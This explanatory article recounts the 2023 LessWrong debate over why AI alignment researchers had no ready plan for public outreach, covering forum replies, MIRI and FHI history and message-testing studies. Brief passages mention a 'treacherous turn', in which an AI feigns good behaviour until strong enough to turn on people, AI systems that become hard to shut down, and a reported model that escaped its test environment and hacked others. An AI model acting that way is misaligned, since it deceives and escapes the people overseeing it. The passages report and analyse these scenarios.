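# Why AI alignment researchers were unprepared when AI became a mainstream issue: the 2023 LessWrong question and its answers

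## The question and the months that prompted it

On 15 July 2023, Ras1513, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, asked why people who had worried about artificial intelligence for about twenty years had no plans ready for persuading everyone else once the public began to pay attention. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment* (2023) was Ras1513's first post. It drew 65 comments and, according to Ras1513's profile page, has a score of 123 points (votes for minus votes against, weighted by the voter's standing). Among the fifty highest-scoring LessWrong posts of that month, it ranks twenty-eighth by score and fourth by number of comments.

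AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Much of it is ordinary engineering, but the people Ras1513 had in mind came to it because they feared that a system more capable than any human could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future if it pursued a goal somewhat different from the intended one. Writers in the field call a danger on that scale an existential risk, or "x-risk".

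Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher and writer, did much to spread that fear. In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit later named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a website for discussing how to reason well, where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. A loose network grew up around MIRI and LessWrong. By 2023 it included the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, newer nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco, safety teams inside AI companies, and donors and organisers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. "The alignment community" here means that whole network. It had no membership list or leadership, so nobody could order it to prepare anything.

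The field was also small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the same spring, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300. Another estimate from the time put the whole field at about 400. Ras1513 saw LessWrong and MIRI as the centre of the field and assumed that any serious effort would start there, or at least be well known there. Several replies disputed this.

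### From ChatGPT to the call for a shutdown

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had impressed people who followed AI, but most other people hadn't noticed them. ChatGPT was free, ran in a browser and answered in plain sentences. Within about two months, analysts estimated that it had 100 million users.

In February 2023 Microsoft put a related chatbot into its Bing search engine, and early testers published conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post from that spring, credits the resulting press furor with shifting the views of some prominent sceptics. One was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who still doubted that language models were really intelligent but had grown more worried, mainly because OpenAI and Microsoft had deployed them so fast and pushed Google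 to hurry too. The post also describes Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast *EconTalk*, as "pretty much won over" after an interview with the writer Erik Hoel. Both cases are anecdotal and do not come from a systematic review.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On 29 March *TIME* published an essay by Yudkowsky, who had not signed because he thought the letter's demands were too weak. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and he wrote that states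 should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He posted the text on LessWrong on 8 April, where it received 271 points.

Within days, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's argument, and people in the room laughed. *Campaign for AI Safety* took the laughter as a sign of how far public debate was from sensible caution. It proposed a campaign to raise awareness of the risk, staffed so far by the author and the author's wife.

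Ras1513 calls this run of events the "Spring 2023 inflection point". MIRI, looking back on the year, also thought that ChatGPT and similar developments had shifted the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without others dismissing them as extreme.

### Advice on publicity, and a meeting with nothing to propose

Ras1513 had noticed a flurry of posts about how to get better at convincing the rest of the world, and linked to three from April 2023. Several posts from those weeks fit the description, and their advice conflicts.

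*AI scares and changing public beliefs* is the most cautious. Its author expected more frightening incidents and wanted the community to learn to use them well, while avoiding a repeat of climate change, where half the public grew more sceptical as the evidence and expert opinion converged. The author attributed this to motivated reasoning and the social rewards of sharing friends' beliefs, and advised speakers to show respect, avoid overstating certainty, give people time to decide, and never let an audience feel that they think it stupid. An expert who announces a 99 per cent chance of doom will strike a busy listener as a crank, however carefully he has reasoned from his assumptions. The author also admitted to having no clear idea how to persuade the public, and to having avoided the subject for years because learning to persuade had always seemed dishonest.

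*Keep Making AI Safety News*, posted on 31 March, urged people to accept every interview, debate and cable-news segment, even hostile ones, arguing that sustained attention mattered more than careful wording. Its model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor who said yes to all media in the 2020 Democratic primary and ended up in the cabinet. April Fools' Day jokes buried the post within a day, so its author wrote a longer one, *Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage*, which added that most people who had seen ChatGPT knew nothing about the risk and that the community might waste the opportunity.

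*The Social Alignment Problem* predicted that persuading the public would be easy. It argued that ordinary people had come away from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* believing that something similar would probably happen, and that the community had wrongly assumed the films had stopped them from taking the idea seriously. The author reported that every AI safety enthusiast they knew who had tried talking to outsiders had been warmly received. But friends and acquaintances are a forgiving audience, and people who agree that killer robots sound bad may still not support a particular law.

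Others worried about the quality of the message. On 7 April the user Casey_ posted *Catching the Eye of Sauron*, which treats addressing the broad public as a grave decision and then discusses what follows once someone has made it. On 29 April Nicholas / Heather Kross posted *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, which told alignment writers that they were at fault when readers misunderstood them. It scored 263 points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a weekly digest of AI news, devoted part of *AI 8 People Can Do Reasonable Things* to the demand for a better plain explanation of why anyone thought AI might kill everyone. One suggestion there was to create something like the endlessly patient teaching book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, limited to this subject.

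Some people in the comment threads were looking for others to organize with. TinkerBird, in *All of TinkerBird's Comments + Replies*, asked whether any group was working on a major public awareness campaign, and suggested starting one if not. In one of the same exchanges, a user named irving summed up the outreach so far as "two podcasts and an opinion piece in Time". That left out a good deal of earlier work, but it is how things looked to an active reader of the forum. Nathan Helm-Burger, replying to TinkerBird's wish for more coordination, pointed out that LessWrong existed for polite debate among people who wanted to understand things better, and that an organization broadcasting one clear message would need to be built quite differently.

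A small exchange from early 2023 concerned policy rather than publicity. It took place in an open comment thread on the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose readership overlaps heavily with LessWrong's. A reader living near Washington, badly frightened by ChatGPT and then by Bing's chatbot, had politically connected acquaintances who might be able to arrange a meeting with a member of Congress. The reader asked what specific policies to propose there, and personally preferred a ban on all AI research, which was plainly an impossible request. Someone replied that "Policy is a bit of an open question," pointed to an online book they had not finished, and suggested that bad publicity might do more than legislation. This was one exchange between two strangers, and somebody working on AI policy in Washington could presumably have given a better answer. Still, the reader had a possible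 way into Congress, looked in a natural place for a policy ask (advocates' term for the specific action they request of a government or company), and did not find one.

By July the news had shifted to institutions. In the week before the question appeared, LessWrong carried posts on OpenAI's new alignment team and on a British government taskforce that was hiring. Mowshowitz's appeal to readers to join the taskforce got 105 points. A link to a paper on regulating the most advanced AI models got 21 points and four comments, and a post by Igor Ivanov asking what everyone was doing in AI governance got 12 points and no comments.

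### What Ras1513 asked

Ras1513 opened the post with a line by Scott Alexander to the effect that the community's epistemic rationality had run well ahead of its instrumental rationality. On LessWrong, epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality means getting what one wants. The epigraph already implies a diagnosis, that the community saw the danger early but did not turn that foresight into influence.

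Ras1513, who asked the question, had read the forum for at least ten years, mostly watching the alignment discussion "float by" and assuming the top people were working on it. The question is not about technical alignment research, which Ras1513 credits almost entirely to the LessWrong community and MIRI, or about outreach to experts in neighbouring fields, where Ras1513 thought people had made a great effort. Nor does Ras1513 fault the community for not campaigning before the subject was culturally relevant.

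Ras1513's remaining question is why nobody had prepared "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon" for this exact moment. Ras1513 imagines a second track of work, running alongside the research from about 2010 to 2020. People on it would have planned media outreach, trained spokespeople, paid for policy advocates and built up political contacts. They would have written accessible material for every level of education and every medium, and prepared answers to each common objection and foreseeable headline. They would also have produced slogans, buttons, bumper stickers and art. A footnote to the word "accessible" adds that the community still could not produce such material.

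The author adds that twenty years is long enough to educate and hire a generation of people and place them in key policy positions "like sleeper cell agents", and that this would probably be much easier than training good alignment researchers. The second footnote cites the Federalist Society as a precedent. Conservative and libertarian law students founded it in 1982, and over the following decades it became the main network from which Republican presidents picked judges. The society drew on law students whose careers led naturally towards the bench, and its founders knew which posts mattered. But anyone attempting the same for AI in 2005 would have had to guess which agencies and committees would matter.

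The question mixes two different requests. A few people can write a plan, store it in a basement and revise it now and then. A network of trusted advocates takes far more work because it has to be active for years before anyone needs it, and it cannot easily wait until the subject is "culturally relevant", as the third exclusion would seem to allow. In the comments, Ras1513 leaned towards the network, suggesting that MIRI, for example, could have set up and funded a policy group in Washington. By 2023 that group would have been pressing for regulation of all training runs or of the production of the chips that AI systems run on. Ras1513 granted that such measures would not remove the danger, but they might delay it.

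Ras1513 writes as though everyone had always known that advanced AI would come from a few giant companies or laboratories, whose incentives and habit of capturing their regulators were familiar from other industries. If everyone had known this, politics would have been an obvious place to prepare. Older members of the forum replied that they had not known it.

Ras1513's evidence that the preparation never happened is the three April posts and the discussion under them. These show that people on LessWrong were starting from first principles five months after ChatGPT, but they cannot show what people elsewhere had been doing. Ras1513 seems to have sensed this, since the last of the closing questions is whether somebody had done the work and Ras1513 had missed it.

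One commenter agreed that people had made mistakes but objected that the post ignored hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past choice by an outcome nobody could have known at the time. Ras1513 agreed completely, and had meant the remark that everything seems obvious in retrospect to cover this. The commenter advised moving that remark to the top, because a post like this can easily read as an attack. Ras1513 did so, explaining in an edit near the top that the post was genuinely asking why something so obvious now was not clear then, and was not trying to blame any person or group.

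## Explanations from the years before ChatGPT: expectations, staff and distrust of outreach

### The basement builder and the sudden jump

One commenter on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment* corrected Ras1513's assumption that everyone had always expected advanced AI to come from a few large companies. The commenter recalled that in the early 2000s, people who worried about AI mostly thought insight mattered far more than resources, and usually imagined a bright person building it in a basement. Ras1513 hadn't known this and immediately agreed that it makes no sense to focus on public policy "if basement guy is the primary actor".

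Besides the basement, the picture included foom, the forum's term for an AI's jump from modest to superhuman ability over days or months as it improves itself. Yudkowsky described this expectation in his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*. He thought a small pool of programmer-teachers could be enough to get an AI to the point where it could improve itself strongly and without help. Its abilities would then rise rapidly to near the limits of its hardware, probably well before it could write its own textbooks on AI.

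If both halves are right, the public would never both know about the danger and have the power to do something about it. Before the jump, the project that matters would be small and cheap and look like many others that come to nothing, so officials would have nothing to inspect and reporters would have no story. After the jump, the AI could outmanoeuvre any government. The outcome would depend on whether the builders know how to make the AI safe, so a person who wants to help should work on that.

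Yudkowsky (2008) reasoned much like this in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate: a local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money, while a majoritarian strategy needs most voters, legislators or researchers to go along. He wrote that majoritarian strategies sometimes work for people who have decades to work on them, but advised against trying one without being willing to devote a whole life to it. Legislation might be enough if a badly made AI could do only limited damage. But he thought AI would most likely make a sharp jump in intelligence, in which case a single bad AI would be fatal, so he focused on making sure the first one was safe.

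He also thought that if no sharp jump came, it should be possible to switch to a majoritarian strategy. This is the weakest step in the argument, because by his own account such a strategy takes decades, so anyone who wants to keep that option has to start building the movement before knowing whether they will need it. He doesn't seem to have been in a hurry. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, another early essay, he recalls journalists reminding him that he thought it wasn't the time to talk about regulation, and asking whether the world didn't need laws to stop reckless builders.

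Many people publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky. He and the economist Robin Hanson debated foom on a shared blog in 2008, where Hanson argued that the transition would be slower and more widely spread. MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013. Critics on LessWrong ridiculed the idea of an AI built in a basement, since IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and Apple's Siri had taken big teams. One commenter replied that Watson had started with two or three people. By 2014 the standard book on the subject, *Superintelligence* by the FHI philosopher Nick Bostrom, allowed for several speeds. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* says the step from human-level to far superhuman AI could take minutes to days, months to years, or decades to centuries. There would be room for politics in all but the fastest of these cases.

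### An essay about alarms, and the years after GPT-2

By 2017 Yudkowsky's argument depended less on the lone builder, but he still expected little from the public. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people can do.

The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone and 10 per cent of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets them moving because everyone knows that everyone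 else has heard it.

Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no such alarm. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can be that wrong, he reasoned, outsiders will keep arguing about every sign until the technology is running. He thought it quite possible that AGI would come out of something like the Manhattan Project, with little visible outside until it was finished. He expected any public panic to be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film, and to be about fairly trivial dangers. He also doubted that a warning would do any good because, under what he called the law of continued failure, institutions that are already making many mistakes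 at once don't become competent when something shocks them.

Somebody who believes all this has little reason to plan for the day the public takes AI seriously, but the same essay contains a good argument for planning. Yudkowsky wrote that if astronomers saw aliens due to land in thirty years, anyone who wanted to wait should at least have a schedule of what to do and when, and that a person without one is just procrastinating. He meant this as a case for starting technical research, but Ras1513's complaint six years later applied the same argument to politics. A commenter under the essay made a similar point, that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so perhaps the community should pick a milestone and train people to act on it. The commenter then partly withdrew the idea, because people ought to be working already.

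The events of 2023 bear out only part of the essay. ChatGPT did not produce agreement about how near AGI was, and one later commenter under the essay wondered whether a machine that seemed smart in conversation was AGI already. But a real advance did catch the attention of the public and governments while the technology was still well short of AGI. In another reply to Ras1513, a commenter identified this as the surprise, writing that until ChatGPT it hadn't been clear that fairly general AI would matter to the public and to regulators well before full AGI.

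Ras1513 accepted that but asked whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 hadn't still left two or three years to prepare. This is a fair objection. One commenter had mostly ignored transformers, the network design behind the GPT models, believing that true AI would need a different one. GPT-3 changed their mind in 2020 because it could pick up a pattern from a single example and write passable programs. Many people had thought writing programs would be nearly impossible for it, since one wrong letter can break a program. GPT-3 also arrived in the first months of Covid, when people were distracted. Another commenter said nobody could tell then whether or when ordinary people would start to care. These replies help explain a slow start in 2020, but they are less convincing for the two and a half years that followed.

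Another commenter thought foom was not the central factor. Most people who worried about AGI had expected foom at the start, but it was less clear that a majority still did in recent years. According to this commenter, nobody had discussed whether the Overton window might shift suddenly, and people assumed they would have time to prepare once it began to move. A different commenter, who had gone to work at an industry lab, had believed for at least a couple of years that alignment would go mainstream, but had imagined the community's requests growing gradually bolder as more people were persuaded. They would have wanted some "huge asks" ready in advance if they had foreseen how quickly the change would come.

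Other writing from the period fits this account. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, explained in a long interview recorded in about 2019 why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of Rohin Shah's newsletter on alignment research, describes researchers who were optimistic that people in machine learning would try to fix the problem as evidence of it mounted. They expected persuasion to happen slowly and mainly inside their own profession. So although foom explains MIRI's actions in 2008 well, it doesn't explain well why the wider community was still unprepared in 2020, when many of its members had already given up the idea.

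### "Who has time to work on this"

At least one person anticipated part of the problem. A commenter who had been a junior researcher at FHI described a discussion there in about 2019 on the bad relations between AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased software and surveillance, and AI safety researchers, here meaning those who worry about catastrophe. The commenter thought the two groups' concerns were compatible, but that loud voices on each side dismissed the other and there was a decent chance of an open quarrel once worries about AI went mainstream.

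The commenter suggested that FHI could help people from each camp attend the other's conferences, or write papers that explained one side's concerns in the other side's language, but said that "no one" had time to do it. The expected quarrel came after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied that the letter drew attention away from harms already happening.

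A second FHI project, on what the staff called robust communication, was even closer to what Ras1513 had in mind. They wanted to build a system for testing whether a public message about existential risk would hold up, along with simple models of future problems that people could share without sounding extreme. The project never got past an early stage because FHI had no one to work on it. The commenter wrote that FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organization, but in practice a topic got about a fifth of one junior person's working time.

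Even with hindsight, the commenter didn't think it would have been better to drop something else. Toby Ord, one of the senior staff, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers that came out in 2020. People at the United Nations read it, and the commenter gives it some of the credit for a few people in the room having sensible views when the Security Council discussed AI in July 2023. The commenter spent their own time on several lines of research, an academic summer school and a number of workshops and camps. They also said that much of FHI's work was more or less what Ras1513 was asking for, and that LessWrong users in 2019 would probably have called Ord's dealings with the UN a waste of time.

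Headcounts make the shortage plausible. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organization consisted of Yudkowsky alone from 2000 to 2004. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on existential risk from AI, and that around three quarters of them did technical research. That left about 100 for strategy, governance and advocacy combined. The essay that counted 300 technical researchers in spring 2023 compared them with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning as a whole. It also counted about seven people on the OpenAI team studying how to keep control of AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

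Still, contingency planning should be compared with the least valuable workshop on the junior researcher's list, not with the best thing anyone at FHI was doing, as the FHI account does. Ord could have kept working on his book. The commenter offers only their own judgement that everything on the list was a better bet than planning. Ras1513 agreed that it would have been wrong to pull qualified researchers off their work. The work needed writers, organizers and lobbyists, who would have needed money more than a background in alignment. Another commenter had begun a non-technical book on AI safety in June 2022 and wished they had started earlier. They thought a large donor should have put up to $1 million, several years before, into five to ten readable books on AI and other major risks.

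Money might not have bought the strategy, though. MIRI (2013) wrote in its plan for the year that good strategic research on AI risk was hard to buy, because very few people knew enough to do it and most existing analysis had never been written up clearly. A donor in 2013 could have paid for books and press officers but still struggled to find anyone who could say what to ask Congress for.

### Doubts about persuading anyone

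Some commenters said that people had opposed outreach on principle. The organizer of the volunteers behind AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, wrote that the subculture had few doers compared with thinkers, and that the thinkers had very little faith in public discussion and sometimes discouraged doers from trying to reach a wide audience. Another commenter said that MIRI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organization that grew out of MIRI, had resisted any marketing push aimed at mass persuasion.

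The commenters gave several reasons for this resistance. A mass movement is hard to steer, and its members might be unable to argue in the careful way valued on LessWrong. Publicity takes time from research. It also tempts people to believe whatever persuades best, and MIRI and CFAR considered a place for clear thinking essential to solving the problem. One person went much further and called every new recruit a liability, because clever or powerful people can do great damage by accident. The example was OpenAI, whose founders had taken the danger of AI seriously and responded, in this commenter's view, by building a company that made AI arrive sooner.

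MIRI's own account is less dramatic. Public outreach had been one of its main activities for years, chiefly through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In early 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI decided to do much less of it. MIRI said it wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and that FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were doing more of their own, with prestige it couldn't match. Mathematics also looked like an easier way to win over academics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of its release. In the outreach part of its *2013 in Review*, MIRI lists a new website, more use of social media and a few general talks, and admits that this was not much.

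An organization may of course leave its less flattering reasons out of a public statement. Taken at face value, however, this was a division of labour, and it went wrong in a way nobody seems to have checked. MIRI left outreach to better-known institutions, FHI among them, and six years later a project on public communication at FHI failed for lack of anyone to work on it. (MIRI eventually reversed course, as the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* records.)

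Better evidence of distrust comes from December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, when Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, posted an essay on LessWrong called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without giving the idea much thought. In a mock dialogue, based on conversations around her over the years, some people propose to save the world by building a perfectly good, godlike AI, then give up after a decade and a half. When others suggest trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

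Commenters disagreed about this. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI in about 2017, said he had been trying ever since to point out that ordinary people, including Uber drivers, easily understand why something smarter than us might be dangerous. He felt that placing hope in outsiders' judgement was close to taboo on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the site, denied this and said that people suggested coordination all the time. He said the real question was what outsiders would do once convinced, since many seemed to start working on making AI more powerful. The pandemic had also lowered his opinion of how the world responds to a threat. Another commenter argued that outsiders grasp the importance of advanced AI more easily than its danger, and that there are many more ways to make the situation worse than better.

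That last argument is serious, and OpenAI is a difficult example for anyone who wants to dismiss it. But it is an argument against going public too early or with the wrong people, and a group can write a plan privately without recruiting anyone. If anything, a group that expected many badly informed newcomers had more reason than most to decide in advance what to tell them.

### The AI Safety Arguments Competition

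The clearest example of these norms at work is from 2022, when people around CAIS ran a competition for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk, some only a sentence long. The organizers wanted to collect material that others could use. One of them later explained that they had never meant to send the entries to anyone, and wasn't sure how one would do outreach with one-liners anyway.

The contest's organizer wrote that nearly all the entries were "not very good", although a few ideas and anecdotes proved useful as inspiration. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, concluded that the community could not crowdsource this kind of writing, and started writing a long overview of AI risks himself, drawing partly on the entries. One prize-winner said they had won some money and made a friend, but had never since noticed a policymaker using language like the winning lines.

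The competition was also very controversial on LessWrong, essentially because people found it too political. The organizer thought norms against political content were reasonable for a research forum, but wrote that they had a "chilling effect" on would-be advocates, whose work many LessWrong readers had come to see as necessary by July 2023. Another commenter believed the controversy had put off talented writers and asking for one-liners had pushed the rest in a bad direction.

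No one has counted the writers who stayed away, and an organizer has an obvious interest in blaming the reception. The poor entries could equally mean that the community had few good popular writers, which would make this a staffing problem again. Still, this small attempt to prepare public arguments took place only months before ChatGPT, and much of the forum's reaction was to ask whether anyone should be doing it.

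### How much hindsight explains

The commenter who raised hindsight bias argued that the world took one path out of many, and that the community might have prepared in vain for the others. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in his 2017 essay. In hindsight we know which signs mattered, so we forget that people at the time had no way to pick them out.

This rough calculation uses illustrative figures, two of them from the thread. Suppose a usable plan for a surge of public interest takes one person a year to write. One reply guessed that any such plan would go out of date every couple of years, since nobody knows far ahead what to ask for or which objections to answer. Keeping a plan current for ten years would then mean writing five, which would take five person-years. FHI could spare 0.2 of a person for a topic, or two person-years over the decade. That is enough time to write two plans, which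 would be current for four of the ten years.

So FHI didn't have enough staff to do it. The field as a whole could have spared the time, since five person-years over a decade is half of one person's time, or about 1/800 of the workforce in 2022. But it couldn't have done the same for every topic. Thirty topics would have needed fifteen people working full time, which is a lot to take from the hundred or so who weren't doing technical work.

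The hindsight objection therefore depends on whether a surge of public interest was just one of those thirty topics. It probably wasn't, because many different events could have caused one, such as an accident, a popular product or a warning from a famous scientist. Not knowing when a surge would come was also no reason to wait. A commenter under the 2017 essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. Even just before the roll that shows a one, the expected wait is still twenty rolls. If a surge had a one-in-twenty chance of coming in any given year, the expected wait would always have been twenty years, but the chance of one within ten years would have been about 40 per cent.

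The excuse of hindsight is more convincing for what the plan would have contained. Someone writing in 2015 could hardly have known to prepare for chatbots or to take a position on limiting the size of training runs. They could have trained a few spokespeople and got to know some congressional staff, and both would have stayed useful longer than any list of requests. But that means building a network rather than writing a document, and it would have taken much more than half of one person's time.

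## What had been prepared by mid-2023, and the replies that reject the premise

### Dan Hendrycks's bet

Dan Hendrycks told Ras1513 that he had expected a huge flood of interest and had begun preparing for it in 2022. He gave two reasons for expecting it. First, he had long thought that Google would see AI as a mortal threat to its search engine once models scored above a certain level on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that he and some colleagues had written in 2020 to test language models, and it looked to him as though a model would reach that level in 2023. GPT-3 had answered about 44 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 86 per cent. Second, many well-connected guests at a rich person's party, some time before ChatGPT, were growing much more anxious about AI.

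Google did become alarmed, but this was within weeks of ChatGPT's release and more because of the product's popularity than an exam score. Most researchers aren't invited to that sort of party, though anyone could have followed the exam scores.

Hendrycks cut back his technical research and started writing. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) was his first attempt to explain existential risk to machine-learning researchers, and it gave them a systematic way to work out how their own projects might raise or lower that risk. By 2023 he thought it had come out about a year too early. He wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) for lay readers in the summer and autumn of 2022, but this time he held the finished paper for months and released it on 28 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4. One commenter was surprised that timing mattered so much, since a journalist can always interview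 a scientist who predicted something a year ago.

The paper starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's proposal that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread faster if they are fitter. Hendrycks thinks competing AI systems will meet these conditions. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a version he wrote for *TIME* when the magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, he imagines a chief executive who lets an AI draft emails, then gives it the whole inbox, then the bank accounts. Companies that delegate less fall behind. Eventually the executive's job is a formality and the economy depends on systems that are hard to switch off, even though nobody built a malicious one.

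Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) called Hendrycks a serious person but questioned why a string of verbal arguments should lead him to put the chance of doom above 80 per cent. It called for a formal model, of which evolutionary biology and economics have many.

Hendrycks began *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in the winter of 2022–23, had a usable draft by April, then restructured and expanded it before it came out in June. The paper sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organizations and rogue AIs. One commenter already thought it a good resource for any reasonably intelligent reader. Hendrycks's largest project was a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, for generalists who wanted to understand the whole subject. He complained that the only way to become an expert on existential risk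 from AI was to live in Berkeley. A commenter thought this too strong, but might have agreed if he had said "visit" instead of "live in". Hendrycks planned to release the book online a section at a time from the end of July 2023, and Taylor & Francis published it in 2024.

This is a self-report from after the event, but the 2022 paper and the arguments competition of the same year confirm that Hendrycks started early. He mostly prepared explanations, though. In his *TIME* article, he asks for regulation before something goes wrong and for generous public funding of safety research, but he doesn't describe what the regulation should require. In July 2023, CAIS was short of money and still trying to raise enough to hire a writer.

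### Which stories persuade people

Hendrycks mentioned in passing that his natural-selection story "apparently" polls much better than stories of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. A commenter asked whether he meant actual polling, and if so, what the numbers were and who the audience was, but nobody in the thread gave any numbers. The question was reasonable, because hardly anyone seems to have been testing messages at the time. In April, Yanni (2023), in *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, had asked the Effective Altruism Forum for research on which messages people remember, like or act on. The first reply pointed to one small group, the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands.

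AI Impacts later came close to testing Hendrycks's remark in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Researchers asked roughly 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something like it, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One argument, the control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest didn't change it.

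The argument closest to Hendrycks's, that competition produces results nobody wants, was among the least effective at raising people's estimates. Arguments about a capable AI with bad goals did better, and the most effective were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to build dangerous tools. If anything, the poll counts against him, but the version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is only two abstract sentences about competition, without the chief executive and the inbox. The ranking is also not very reliable, because at most about 45 people read each argument and the one about music raised more estimates than two of the real ones.

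A better-designed experiment followed in October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Having to choose stopped people from rating every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

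Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The forced choice showed which messages people preferred, but a less popular message might still have worked on its own, and nobody had to sign a real petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The experiment also didn't compare one existential risk scenario with another, so there is still no published data to support Hendrycks's remark.

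The results are also awkward for Ras1513, who proposed in a comment telling people that Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, was really happening and asking them to help stop it. Ras1513 thought condescension had prevented this, because LessWrong readers know the films are a poor model of the danger and so write 5,000-word posts that only other insiders can follow. Another commenter had quoted the novelist Bruce Sterling's observation that a thousand novels and films about killer robots had hardly slowed anybody down. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films lead audiences to associate AI takeover with superhero villains rather than serious policy.

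A real incident may do what the films can't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which one sequence of messages worked with men and women in both political camps. It started with present harms such as lost jobs, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Somebody could have set up a way to test such messages in 2015, even though nobody could have written the middle part then. According to *Messages, frames and messengers*, a recent forum post, this still hasn't quite happened. The post proposes an AI counterpart to Climate Outreach, a British organization that turns audience research into free guides and trains people to use them.

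### "I reject the premise"

One reply to Ras1513 began with those words and said that public communication had gone "pretty dang well" since ChatGPT. Its author listed a statement with credible signatories, sympathetic articles in practically every mainstream Western newspaper, a receptive public and British government money, all within months of FTX's collapse. The author thought this obviously resulted from twenty years of groundwork.

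The strongest item is the statement CAIS published on 30 May 2023. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), several hundred researchers and developers signed it, including pioneers of the field and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier, people at a White House briefing had laughed at the idea that AI might kill everyone.

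Many AI researchers shared the signatories' concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey conducted in late 2023, found that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, depending on the wording of the question. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. If others like him also declined, the true share is lower.

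The groundwork's contribution is harder to judge. The groundwork had made the argument familiar to the signatories, and CAIS had the staff to collect their names. But the signatories had also just seen GPT-4, and nobody knows how many would have signed a year earlier.

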